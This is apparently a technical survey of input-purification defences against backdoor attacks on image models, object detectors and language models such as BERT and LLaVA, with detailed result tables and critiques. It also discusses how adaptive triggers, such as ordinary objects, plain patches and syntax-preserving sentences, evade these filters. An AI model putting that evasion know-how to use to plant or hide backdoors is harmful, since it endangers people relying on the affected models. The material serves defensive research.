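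| Trigger | No defence | Six functions, original model | Six functions, retrained model | Three functions, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly invisible | 90.0% / 98.5% | 61.0% / 42.0% | 79.0% / 20.5% | 81.0% / 18.0% |
| Small and visible | 89.5% / 99.0% | 64.5% / 13.5% | 80.5% / 8.0% | 82.5% / 8.0% |
| Watermark | 96.0% / 100% | 40.0% / 36.0% | 84.0% / 1.0% | 91.0% / 1.0% |

Retraining mainly improved accuracy, because the model learned to recognise distorted pictures. On the celebrity photographs, it raised benign accuracy behind the same filter from 40% to 84%. Retraining without a filter was unreliable. It removed the watermark backdoor completely but left a square trigger on the same photographs with an ASR of 100%.

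Across eight attacks, five of which were not used in the search, the full method lowered the average ASR from 95.4% to 5.3%. ShrinkPad left it at 50.2% and Flip at 41.7%. All three had an average benign accuracy of 83% to 84%, compared with 90.7% with no defence. Qiu and colleagues used only 200 pictures for each measurement, so an ASR of 1% means two pictures. A bigger limitation is that the user needs the model's weights and thousands of clean pictures, because the method repairs the model as well as filtering its inputs. A customer who can only query the model through an interface can't use it.

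### Dropping and shuffling patches

The networks discussed so far were mostly convolutional, meaning that they scan the picture with small pattern detectors. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much like the tokens of a sentence. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2023) found that the benign accuracy of these models on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs dropped only slightly when almost half of the picture was missing. But the ASR of a small square trigger fell substantially when much less of it was missing.

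Shuffling the patches had the opposite effect. It scrambled the objects, so benign accuracy fell sharply, but a trigger spread over the whole picture, such as a faint reflection, still worked. Shuffling would therefore be a very poor purifying filter. Doan and colleagues used both operations for detection instead.

One detector drops random patches from an image several times and counts how often the label changes. Frequent changes are suspicious because the dropped patches sometimes include part of a small trigger. The detector then shuffles the patches several times and treats an image as suspicious if its label rarely changes. The user sets the thresholds for both tests with fewer than 1,000 clean images.

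For the square trigger on a standard vision transformer, the detector caught 90.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones. For traffic signs, the figures were 94.9% and 1.2%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it caught 95.8% but wrongly flagged 35% of clean images. Doan and colleagues' text gives a false-alarm rate below 3%, which is true only of the first two datasets. With the reflection trigger, the detector caught 84% to 91% and wrongly flagged 4% to 17%. The method was generally less reliable on convolutional networks, and it requires many queries per input instead of one.

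### Shrinking, rebuilding and filtering by frequency

*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) ranks ten simple transformations, most of them followed by an operation that roughly undoes the damage, such as sharpening after a blur. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and five kinds of trigger, halving the image size and enlarging it again lowered the average ASR most, and blurring and sharpening came second. JPEG compression, noise with denoising, rotation and five other operations did worse. With only 100 images, small differences in this ranking mean little.

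Miah and Bi avoid ShrinkPad's black border because they blame it for a large loss of benign accuracy. Measurements of that loss vary enormously. These are the results for square patch triggers:

| Study | Pictures | Benign accuracy without and with ShrinkPad | ASR with ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhai and colleagues (ResNet-34) | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% → 91.4% | 1.5% |
| *Lite-BD* | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% → 69.9% | 49.5% |
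| *Lite-BD* | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 95.2% → 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 96.0% → 94.5% | 8.0% |
| *Lite-BD* | Traffic signs | 94.7% → 9.1% | 16.2% |

How the models were trained probably explains much of this. Li, Zhai and colleagues trained theirs on randomly padded and cropped pictures, and added the square after the padding and cropping. The networks therefore learned to handle shifted objects and borders, but the trigger was always in the same place during training, which is ideal for ShrinkPad. The amount of shrinking may also differ between studies. A user can't change how a supplier trained a finished model, but they can test the filter on some of their own labelled pictures before relying on it.

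The first of Lite-BD's two stages shrinks the picture by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, a model trained on other pictures to fill in plausible detail. The trigger is unlike anything in those pictures, so the network shouldn't redraw it. If the suspect model then gives a different label, this stage treats the change as a sign of a broken trigger and passes the new picture on.

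If the label stays the same, the second stage splits the picture into frequency bands and makes a set of candidate pictures, each with one band removed. The suspect model labels each candidate. If any labels change, the filter chooses the candidate without the highest-frequency band and sharpens its edges. It removes that band because fine detail usually matters least to the object. If no label changes, the filter passes on the original picture.

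Miah and Bi tested the stages separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures per attack. The ASRs show why they need both:

| Trigger | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Slight warp | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| Stripes across the picture | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

Shrinking, like blurring, fails against the smooth pattern because the pattern is too coarse. Removing a single frequency band fails against the square because its sharp edges spread it over many bands. Against stripes, the two stages together did worse than the frequency filter alone, possibly because the super-resolution network redraws the stripes before the filter runs.

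Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the better version of the filter lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.9% to 7.2% and benign accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2%. The model classified 82.1% of the triggered images correctly. On traffic signs, the average ASR was 20.0% and benign accuracy was 82.6%, but a plain square patch still succeeded 54.4% of the time. The choice of super-resolution network can greatly affect the ASR. For one patch trigger on traffic signs, it was 12.5% with one network and 83.0% with the other.

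When Miah and Bi shrank the pictures more in the first stage, the ASR fell, but the model also classified fewer triggered pictures correctly. The test for changed labels also harms clean pictures, because whenever a transformation changes a correct label, the filter treats the change as a sign of a broken trigger and passes on the damaged picture. The second stage creates several more chances for this error on each clean picture.

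The average running time on CIFAR-10 was 0.05 seconds per picture, compared with 1.7 and 6.2 seconds for two filters that rebuild pictures with diffusion models. This average comes from attacks, many of which the first stage stopped in about 0.02 seconds. The smooth pattern, which usually needed both stages, took 0.12 seconds. Most clean pictures also go through both stages, so 0.12 seconds is probably closer to the running time in ordinary use. The second stage also adds a query to the suspect model for every frequency band.

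## Rebuilding the image with a generative or trained model

A fixed transformation has to be mild, because the suspect model must still recognise the result. A filter can damage the picture far more if another model repairs it afterwards. Most such filters destroy part of the input and restore it with a model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. That model should therefore redraw the stop sign but not the yellow square. The method fails if enough of the trigger survives to guide the restoration, or if the trigger resembles something that belongs in a picture.

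### Redrawing everything with an autoencoder

In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava placed an autoencoder in front of a suspect model. According to Chen and colleagues, who designed REFINE, this was the first input filter against backdoors. An autoencoder's encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both to make the output as close to the input as possible. The list is too short to describe every possible picture, so the autoencoder keeps what is common in its training pictures and loses the rest. Liu and colleagues report that it made 90.2% of triggers ineffective. Using it requires no knowledge of the suspect model.

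A simplified autoencoder might describe each CIFAR-10 picture as a sum of 100 basic patterns, chosen because they fit ordinary photographs well, and discard whatever doesn't fit. When it redraws a picture containing a trigger, the result is the redrawn clean picture plus the part of the trigger that fits the 100 patterns. A picture has 3,072 numbers, so a random speckle trigger keeps on average 100/3,072 = 3.3% of its energy (the sum of its squared values), or about 18% of its amplitude. With 1,000 patterns, the pictures are sharper, but the speckle keeps 33% of its energy and 57% of its amplitude. A smooth trigger, such as a gradual darkening from left to right, survives much better because ordinary photographs contain such shading and the autoencoder needs patterns for it.

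### Cutting out the suspicious part

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes only the region that seems to contain the trigger, on the assumption that the trigger influences the prediction more than anything else in the picture. According to *ODPure*, this approach uses a method such as Grad-CAM to mark the pixels on which the prediction mainly depends, then a generative model to paint over them. In an example on the *Februus* project page, a backdoored model classifies a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a 100 km/h speed limit sign. Februus cuts out the note, fills the hole to match the rest of the sign and passes the result to the model.

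On a clean stop sign, the most influential region is probably the word "STOP", so the filter may cut out the part the model uses to recognize the sign and rely on the restoring model to redraw it. If the cut misses an edge of the note, the restoring model may extend the yellow into the hole, since it fills holes to match their surroundings. Grad-CAM also needs gradients from inside the model, which a customer who can only query the model can't get.

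BDMAE, the filter in *Mask and Restore* (2023), searches for the trigger without using gradients. It divides the image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, hides some of them and has a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in missing patches, redraw them. Even with three quarters of the patches hidden, the remaining 49 are usually enough to recover the main content. If a region looks different after redrawing and the suspect model's label also changes, the region probably contains the trigger. BDMAE refines its estimate of the trigger's location using the typical shape of triggers, then blends redrawn patches into the original image there.

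This search suits a trigger confined to a small region, such as a sticker. A slight warp affects all 196 patches, so the visible patches carry the trigger too, and no single region stands out. Yu and colleagues measured how much BDMAE changed warped pictures, and their result corresponds to a typical difference of only about 2.4 brightness levels out of 255. The pictures looked excellent because BDMAE had barely changed them, which also left the trigger in place. The current title of *Mask and Restore* limits the method to "local attacks".

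### Noise, blur and diffusion models

During training, a diffusion model receives pictures with various amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A filter starts partway through this process by adding some noise to the suspicious picture and then using the model to clean it.

The noising step replaces each pixel value x with √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a smaller a means more noise. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a = 0.64, each value becomes 0.8x + 0.6ε. A faint trigger of ±0.05 shrinks to ±0.04, a fifteenth of the noise's standard deviation, and the diffusion model will probably remove it along with the noise unless the trigger forms a coherent pattern over many pixels. In a black-and-white patch, neighbouring squares differ by 2, which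 shrinks to 1.6 and still stands out. The outlines of the stop sign also stand out, so the diffusion model restores both, and adding enough noise to hide the patch would hide the sign as well.

One remedy is to vary the noise across the picture. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, designed a filter that adds more noise to the most salient pixels, where they expect the trigger to be. SampDetox adds weak noise everywhere to remove faint triggers, then looks for visible triggers by comparing the structure of the pictures and adds strong noise only where it finds them. Both filters depend on locating a visible trigger correctly.

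ZIP (zero-shot image purification) blurs the picture and converts it to grey instead of adding noise. A diffusion model then restores the colour and detail, using the damaged picture as a guide to keep the scene the same. Any part of the trigger that survives the blur therefore also guides the restoration. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, with a backdoor that replaced words in its descriptions, so that two dogs became two cats. ZIP preserved clean pictures well, but the trigger patterns often reappeared in the restored pictures and still activated the backdoor, especially when they were patches. *BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way. Its own filter targets triggers in several stages, from the most visible to the least visible.

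### Contradictory results for ZIP

Four groups tested ZIP against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and got very different results. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these tests.

| Study | Patch | Benign accuracy | ASR | Triggered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2×2 pixels | 82.6% | 0.9% | 82.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3×3 pixels | 82.0% | 19.1% | not reported |
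| *Lite-BD* | square patch | 88.6% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Ahlers and colleagues | square patch | not reported | not reported | 27.2% |

Results for SampDetox vary just as much. With SampDetox applied, the ASR of a patch attack was 1.0% in Yu and colleagues' test and 98.8% in *Lite-BD*. Patch size probably explains part of this variation, since a blur mixes a 2×2 patch with its surroundings more thoroughly than a larger one. Blur strength and the way each group trained its models may matter too. Each group was also promoting its own defence, so none had much reason to tune ZIP carefully.

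Ahlers and colleagues provide the broadest outside test of ZIP. Their own method, FIRE, isn't an input filter because it corrects numbers inside the model. In their tests of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with one network, the model correctly classified between 0.55% and 63.24% of triggered pictures after ZIP processed them, with an average of 39%. ShrinkPad averaged 59%. Across two datasets and two networks, ShrinkPad did better than ZIP in 17 of 21 cases, and it took about 3 to 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 1.4 seconds for ZIP. The traffic-sign results for ZIP are all multiples of 1/256, so they probably come from only 256 pictures. Ahlers and colleagues don't report benign accuracy for either filter, and they didn't test BDMAE or SampDetox.

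### REFINE: a trained filter with shuffled labels

The filters above are designed to return an image that the suspect model will classify as before, so they must keep the features the model uses, which may include the trigger. REFINE avoids this constraint by training a filter that makes the model give a prearranged wrong label, then translating that label back.

Suppose the translation table changes the model's label "ship" to "frog". The filter must then turn a photograph of a frog into an image the model classifies as a ship, so that the user reads "frog". The filtered image doesn't have to look like a frog or a ship to a human. If T is the filter, F the suspect model and M the translation, the final label for an image x is M(F(T(x))). The defender picks M at random before training the filter, but every label must map to a different one.

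The filter T is a U-Net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. To train it, the defender needs the weights of the suspect model F and a set of clean pictures. The pictures don't need labels, because F supplies them. F's weights stay fixed during training, and gradients pass back through F into T. Training minimises L_ce + λL_sup, where λ balances the two losses.

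The cross-entropy loss, L_ce, keeps the final answers correct. For each picture, it is −log p, where p is the probability that the translated output gives to the label the model originally chose. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1.

The supervised contrastive loss, L_sup, makes filtered pictures with the same label more alike and pushes those with different labels apart. For a filtered picture u and another picture v with the same label, the loss is

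−log [exp(u·v/τ) / Σ exp(u·w/τ)],

where the sum runs over every other filtered picture w in the batch, u·v measures similarity, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between degrees of similarity. The full loss averages this over all the pictures v that share u's label, and adds up the results for every u. Take a batch with only one picture of the same label and one of a different label, and let τ = 0.1. If their similarities to u are both 0.5, the loss is log 2 = 0.69. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.0003.

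Chen and colleagues compared the filters on CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet-18. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then ASR, in per cent:

| Attack and trigger | No defence | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (3×3 patch) | 91.2 / 100 | 84.5 / 13.4 | 89.5 / 3.2 | 82.0 / 19.1 | 90.4 / 0.8 |
| Blended (faint cartoon over the picture) | 91.0 / 100 | 84.0 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 84.8 | 81.5 / 3.7 | 89.9 / 1.7 |
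| WaNet (slight warp) | 91.2 / 100 | 84.5 / 34.8 | 87.5 / 99.9 | 81.8 / 7.6 | 90.3 / 1.0 |
| PhysicalBA (patch, trained to survive shifts and similar changes) | 93.8 / 100 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 93.1 / 3.8 | 78.3 / 25.2 | 90.8 / 1.7 |
| BATT (rotation) | 92.5 / 100 | 86.1 / 100 | 91.7 / 100 | 82.3 / 98.9 | 90.5 / 1.2 |
| Label-consistent (same patch as BadNets) | 92.1 / 96.0 | 85.9 / 9.6 | 90.2 / 4.6 | 81.9 / 90.1 | 91.0 / 0.8 |
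| Adaptive-Patch | 91.3 / 97.2 | 84.4 / 9.3 | 89.1 / 10.3 | 81.7 / 78.5 | 90.3 / 0.8 |

As expected from its design, BDMAE achieves low ASRs for patches but has almost no effect on the warp. The rotation trigger defeats all three older filters because the trigger is the angle of the whole picture, and restoring a blurred picture of a tilted car sharpens the car but leaves it tilted.

ZIP's results for BadNets and the label-consistent attack are more surprising, because both attacks use the same patch but the ASR is 19.1% for BadNets and 90.1% for the label-consistent attack. In the label-consistent attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, and the attacker distorts the objects in them so that the network relies more on the patch. The network may then respond to weaker traces of the patch. If so, testing a filter on one backdoored model is a poor guide to how it will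 perform on another model with the same trigger.

### What the shuffle does to the attack success rate

REFINE's ASRs are very low, but the label shuffle would make them low even if the trigger survived. Suppose a triggered picture of a stop sign passes through T with its trigger still working, and the model outputs the attacker's class, "speed limit". The translation then changes "speed limit" to some other class, because every label moves. The ASR counts only "speed limit" outputs, so this counts as a failed attack even though the backdoor worked and the stop sign still has the wrong label.

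Chen and colleagues' ablation, which removed one component at a time, fits this explanation. Removing the shuffle raised the BadNets ASR from 0.68% to 70.76%, while benign accuracy hardly changed (90.92% with the shuffle, 91.23% without). For the warp, it raised the ASR from 0.88% to 99.53%. Chen and colleagues instead think that without the shuffle, the filter has to preserve the original features and so can't change the picture enough to break the trigger. Both effects could contribute. Poison accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that return to their true class, would distinguish them, but Chen and colleagues report only benign accuracy and ASR.

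Some of REFINE's results suggest that the trained filter itself breaks triggers. The PhysicalBA trigger had an ASR of only 1.60% without the shuffle. With a vision transformer as the suspect model, REFINE raised benign accuracy in the BadNets test from 66.98% to 75.97%, so the filter had apparently learned to do part of the classification. It learned this from clean pictures, so its training did not teach it to respond to a trigger. The contrastive loss matters less, since removing it lowered benign accuracy in the BadNets test from 90.92% to 89.26% and left the ASR at 1.43%.

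Training took 37 minutes on one graphics card, and the filter and model together then processed 10,000 pictures in 6.3 seconds. The filter needs plenty of clean data. Benign accuracy fell from 91.20% with all the CIFAR-10 pictures to 83.93% with a fifth of them. It was 88.39% with pictures of the same ten classes from a different source, CINIC-10.

When the defender doesn't have the model's weights, Chen and colleagues first train a copy of the suspect model to match its confidence scores on clean pictures, then train the filter on the copy. In the BadNets test, the filter gave the original model a benign accuracy of 88.17% and an ASR of 0.36%. The copy alone had a benign accuracy of 91.20% and an ASR of 1.24%. It had learned to classify pictures without learning the backdoor, which was roughly true for six of the seven attacks, all but the warp. A defender who can make such a copy might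 therefore do better to use it instead of the original model.

### REFINE's theorem

Chen and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about how much a filter can change the model's output. Let f(x) be the features from which the model computes its K class probabilities F(x). Let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of f(x) over all inputs and that of f(T(x)) over all filtered inputs. This is the smallest average distance over which the points of one distribution would have to move to form the other. The theorem states that

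E‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁.

The left side is the average change in the probabilities. The factor α is the largest ratio between the probability of a filtered picture given its original and the overall probability of that filtered picture.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a filter that barely moves the features can't change the model's answer to a triggered picture much. They therefore want a filter that can move the features further, which the shuffled labels allow. But the theorem only sets an upper limit, so a larger W₁ allows a larger change in the output but doesn't guarantee one, or guarantee that a change leads to the correct class. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy on clean pictures either, which is why they need the cross-entropy loss.

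The inequality also appears to be false as stated. An apparent counterexample is a filter that swaps two equally likely pictures, a cat and a dog. The filtered pictures have the same distribution as the originals, so W₁ = 0. Here α = 2, and the right side is zero. If the model gives the cat probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and the dog (0.01, 0.99), the filter changes every prediction by √(0.98² + 0.98²) = 1.39, which is the left side. The proof seems to go wrong where it picks the classes with the largest change separately for each pair of pictures, then averages as if those classes were the same for every pair.

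Even a corrected version with the same α would be of little practical use, so the case for REFINE depends on its experiments. If a filter turns 10,000 equally likely pictures into 10,000 different ones, α is 10,000. The probabilities can never change by more than √2, so with ten classes the limit restricts the change only if W₁ is below √2/(2 × 10,000 × √10), or about 0.00002.

### How strong was REFINE's adaptive test?

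Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works and continues to train the backdoored model together with a simulated filter and a random shuffle, hoping that the real filter will have little left to change. On CIFAR-10, REFINE reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.98% and benign accuracy from 84.53% to 83.05%. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger images, the attack success rate with REFINE was 1.09%.

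The attacker couldn't know the defender's shuffle or trained filter, which is realistic because the defender creates both after receiving the model. But the attacker was weak in other ways. The attacker trained the model to keep its backdoor when there was no filter and to classify clean pictures correctly through a simulated filter, but didn't explicitly train the trigger to survive the simulated filter, which is what an adaptive attacker would want most. The test also counted an attack as successful only if the model output the attacker's original target class. An attacker who only wants a car to misread a stop sign would accept any wrong label, and so doesn't need to know the shuffle.

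### SemPurify: restoring from a description

SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, rebuilds a picture from a description of it as well as a blurred copy. An image-tagging model first produces tags such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy", along with embeddings that record finer visual features. SemPurify then blurs the picture, and Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, redraws it, using the blurred copy for the layout and the tags and embeddings for the content.

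The method assumes that the trigger hardly affects the description. In one example, a patch made the suspect model classify a church as a dog. The patch added two tags to the description, "daylight" and "lead to", neither related to dogs. The tagging model comes from a different source and has no backdoor, so it processes the patch as just a small, odd detail in the image.

Yu and colleagues averaged the results over five attacks on each of three datasets. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

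| Dataset | Benign accuracy without and with SemPurify | ASR | Poison accuracy | Poison accuracy with ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% → 86.3% | 1.2% | 85.0% | 71.7% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% → 90.8% | 2.4% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| Imagenette | 86.2% → 83.7% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 78.8% |

The poison accuracies show that the model again assigned most triggered pictures to their true class, which REFINE's results can't show. The loss of seven percentage points of accuracy on clean traffic signs is still serious for a car.

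The tags contribute less than the embeddings. In the patch test on Imagenette, embeddings alone gave a benign accuracy of 83.21%, tags alone 68.84%, and both together 83.18%. Adding tags to the embeddings helped more when the trigger was a faint cartoon, raising benign accuracy from 73.42% to 79.36%. For the warp on the same dataset, Yu and colleagues report two poison accuracies for the full method, 82.34% in the main comparison and 76.91% in the ablation, without explaining the difference.

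They also tested SemPurify on two other kinds of model. It lowered the ASR of a backdoored CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, from 99.3% to 3.2% on photographs of pets, and benign accuracy fell from 96.0% to 93.4%. It largely suppressed the attacker's picture in the output of a backdoored super-resolution model, but the similarity between the model's ordinary output and the correct picture fell from 0.89 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means identical.

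SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, about half as long as ZIP, while SampDetox took 12 seconds. SemPurify needed 5.8 GB of memory, compared with 1.6 GB for ZIP. Yu and colleagues report no test with an adaptive trigger. An attacker could use an ordinary object, such as a particular hat, because the tagging model would probably list it and Stable Diffusion would then draw it back in.

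### ODPure: voting over 45 restored copies

ODPure, published in September 2026, is a purifying filter for object detectors, which mark every object in a picture with a box and a class. A backdoor can make a detector misclassify objects, miss them or report objects that don't exist. A filter has to preserve many objects at once, along with the edges that the detector needs to place its boxes.

ODPure damages the picture in 15 ways, including blur, noise, simulated snow and JPEG compression, each at three strengths. A diffusion model restores all 45 copies, and the detector processes each one. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same class and nearly the same position. It keeps a group only if about ten boxes agree closely enough, and reports the group's highest-confidence box. This should work because real objects should reappear in most copies, while a trigger's effects should be inconsistent.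 The threshold is fairly low, however, so a false object could pass by appearing in fewer than a quarter of the copies.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when they find the right objects and lower when they draw false boxes. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, a wrong-class backdoor in the detector YOLO reduced the mAP on triggered pictures to 0.4%. ODPure raised it to 52.0%, close to the 52.8% for clean pictures, and cut the ASR from 94.6% to 1.5%. ZIP achieved a similar ASR of 2.8% but an mAP of only 30.6%, presumably because it loses too much fine detail.

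Restoration accounts for most of the benefit. In a test with a backdoor that hides objects, also on COCO, the ASR was 25.4% with the full method and 94.5% when voting over the 45 damaged copies without restoring them. With a single blurred and restored copy it was 30.0%, so the other 44 copies lowered it by less than five percentage points. On a second dataset, VOC, they lowered it from 37.4% to 20.8%. The full method takes about 15 seconds per picture, which is acceptable for checking stored pictures but too slow for a moving car. Nearly all of that time is spent on restoration, so a single copy should take about a third of a second.

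*ODPure* also reports two adaptive tests. A sticker of a Poké Ball, the red-and-white ball from the Pokémon games, might pass for a real object that the diffusion model would restore. A plain white patch has no fine detail for the damage to destroy. These are the ASRs that remained across two detectors and two datasets:

| Effect of the backdoor | Usual trigger (chessboard) | Poké Ball sticker | Plain white patch |
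|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
| Missing object | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| False object | 0.0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

The main text of *ODPure* reports a reduction of over 60% for the white patch, but the largest reduction in the twelve results was 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%. The white patch was only 15 pixels wide in every test, while the chessboard was 29 pixels wide in the wrong-class and missing-object tests. A larger white patch might survive more often.

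## Deleting, normalising and paraphrasing text

Text filters delete, respell or replace words. The mildest change single characters, and the most drastic use a language model to rewrite the whole text. Larger edits disable more kinds of trigger but are also more likely to change the text's meaning.

### Cleaning up characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that look alike and some that are invisible. Most fonts draw the Latin "a" (number 97) and the Cyrillic "а" (number 1072) identically. Chen, Salem and colleagues used invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, as triggers.

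A clean-up filter handles character-level triggers in several steps. Unicode normalisation replaces variant forms of a character with a standard form. The NFKC form, for example, changes the wide "ｃ" of East Asian typography to an ordinary "c". NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", because it is a separate letter, so the filter also needs a table of look-alike letters. Another step deletes zero-width characters, which normalisation leaves in place. Finally, a spelling corrector can turn a misspelling such as "beautifull" back into "beautiful".

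Tokenisation alone doesn't disable these triggers, because a disguised word still becomes one or more tokens that a model can learn to recognise. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that misspell a word so that the tokeniser produces the unknown-word token, which acts as the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) also covers attacks that tie the backdoor to this token. The text has to be cleaned before tokenisation, because the unknown-word token doesn't show which word it replaced.

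Character clean-up stops only triggers that depend on unusual characters or spellings. The trigger "cf" consists of two ordinary letters, and a spelling corrector might change it to "of" or leave it alone as an abbreviation. Triggers that are correctly spelled words, whole sentences or sentence structures pass through unchanged. Clean-up can also damage legitimate text. NFKC turns "10²" into "102", removing zero-width characters misspells some Persian words, and a spelling corrector may change a surname. These problems are rare in ordinary English prose and the steps require almost no computation, so clean-up is a sensible first stage.

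### ONION: deleting words that don't fit

The word "cf" is easy to spot because it doesn't belong in the sentence. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this observation to filter text. It measures a text's perplexity with the language model GPT-2. Perplexity is P^(−1/n), where P is the probability the model gives to the whole text and n is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Less natural text has a higher perplexity.

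ONION calculates the perplexity p₀ of the complete sentence. For each word i, it then calculates the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence with only that word removed. The word's suspicion score is fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. A positive score means the sentence reads more naturally without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the suspect model.

Take the six-word sentence "The acting was cf utterly soporific", with invented perplexities and p₀ = 400:

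| Word removed | Perplexity pᵢ | Score fᵢ = 400 − pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| The | 430 | −30 |
| acting | 520 | −120 |
| was | 460 | −60 |
| cf | 130 | 270 |
| utterly | 385 | 15 |
| soporific | 340 | 60 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf", and the model receives "The acting was utterly soporific". With a threshold of 0, it also deletes "utterly" and "soporific", because GPT-2 assigns low probability to rare words wherever they occur. The model then receives "The acting was", which no longer includes the reviewer's opinion.

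The real scores overlap in the same way. In Qi and colleagues' examples, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review, while the ordinary word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. Any threshold that removes "mb" also removes "soccer". The defender can choose the lowest threshold that preserves accuracy on a set of clean texts, or use 0 if there is no such set.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT and an older type of network, with five attacks and three datasets (film reviews, tweets and news). On average, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 56 percentage points and benign accuracy by about one. For BERT with rare-word triggers, however, the ASR was still fairly high, at 40% on film reviews and 52% to 53% on tweets and news. Each tweet contained three trigger words and each news text contained five, so there were more for the filter to find.

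ONION missed the trigger word in 222 of 912 film reviews that each contained one. The attack succeeded on all 222, regardless of how many other words ONION deleted. ONION removed the trigger from the other 690 reviews, where the ASR was 18%, some of which is probably ordinary classification error.

ONION left 71% of clean reviews unchanged. The model classified 90% of these correctly, but only about 82% of the reviews that lost at least one word. The deletions may not explain all of this difference, because reviews with unusual words are probably harder to classify anyway.

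In later measurements, the accuracy loss is often more than one percentage point. In *Patronus* (2025), a study of backdoors in pre-trained language models, ONION lowered benign accuracy on film reviews from 91.9% to 79.1% and still left an ASR of 45.0%. On an email dataset, it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

ONION is also slow, since it needs one evaluation by GPT-2 for the whole text and another for each word. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, measured 32 minutes for 5,000 texts, or about 0.4 seconds each. A text twice as long needs about twice as many evaluations, and each takes longer. A 1,000-word chatbot prompt would need 1,001 evaluations, and GPT-2 can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once.

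### Scoring words from both sides

*MSDT* (Roh, Cheng and Fang, 2022) replaces ONION's GPT-2 with BERT, which is trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides. Masked-language-model scoring hides each token in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden tokens. MSDT calculates this score for every version of the text with one token missing, and deletes a token if the score without it is far from the average. A text of 20 tokens has 20 shortened versions with 19 tokens to hide in each, so MSDT needs 380 predictions, compared with ONION's 21 evaluations.

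Roh and colleagues tested both filters on BERT with rare-word triggers, which had an ASR of 100% without a filter:

| Dataset | ASR with ONION | ASR with MSDT | Accuracy lost with ONION | Accuracy lost with MSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 15.6% | 20.5% | 1.9 points | 0.04 points |
| News (AG News) | 52.3% | 22.0% | 0.4 points | 11.3 points |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 57.7% | 16.0% | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |

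The only clear improvement is on DBpedia. On AG News, MSDT's lower ASR came with an eleven-point loss of accuracy. ONION's AG News figures match those in the original study, which tuned the threshold to protect accuracy, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. MSDT still looks for single tokens that don't fit the context, so it has no obvious advantage against a trigger that fits.

### Triggers that fit the text

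ONION can catch a trigger even when it is a common word. In Qi and colleagues' tests on BERT and film reviews, the filter lowered the ASR of frequent words to 39%, about the same as for rare ones, because the attack had inserted them at random positions. ONION is much less likely to delete a word that reads naturally in its sentence. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), which attacks models that produce text, used triggers that preserve the sentence's syntax, and ONION missed far more of them than it found.

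Whole-sentence triggers are also hard to filter out, because deleting a single word makes the text less natural. Removing "watched" from "I watched this movie", for example, leaves "I this movie", so the filter tends to keep the word. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) inserted the full sentence into film reviews, and the ASR was still 81% after filtering. It was 37% when they inserted the proverb "no cross, no crown" into news texts, perhaps because the proverb fits so badly there.

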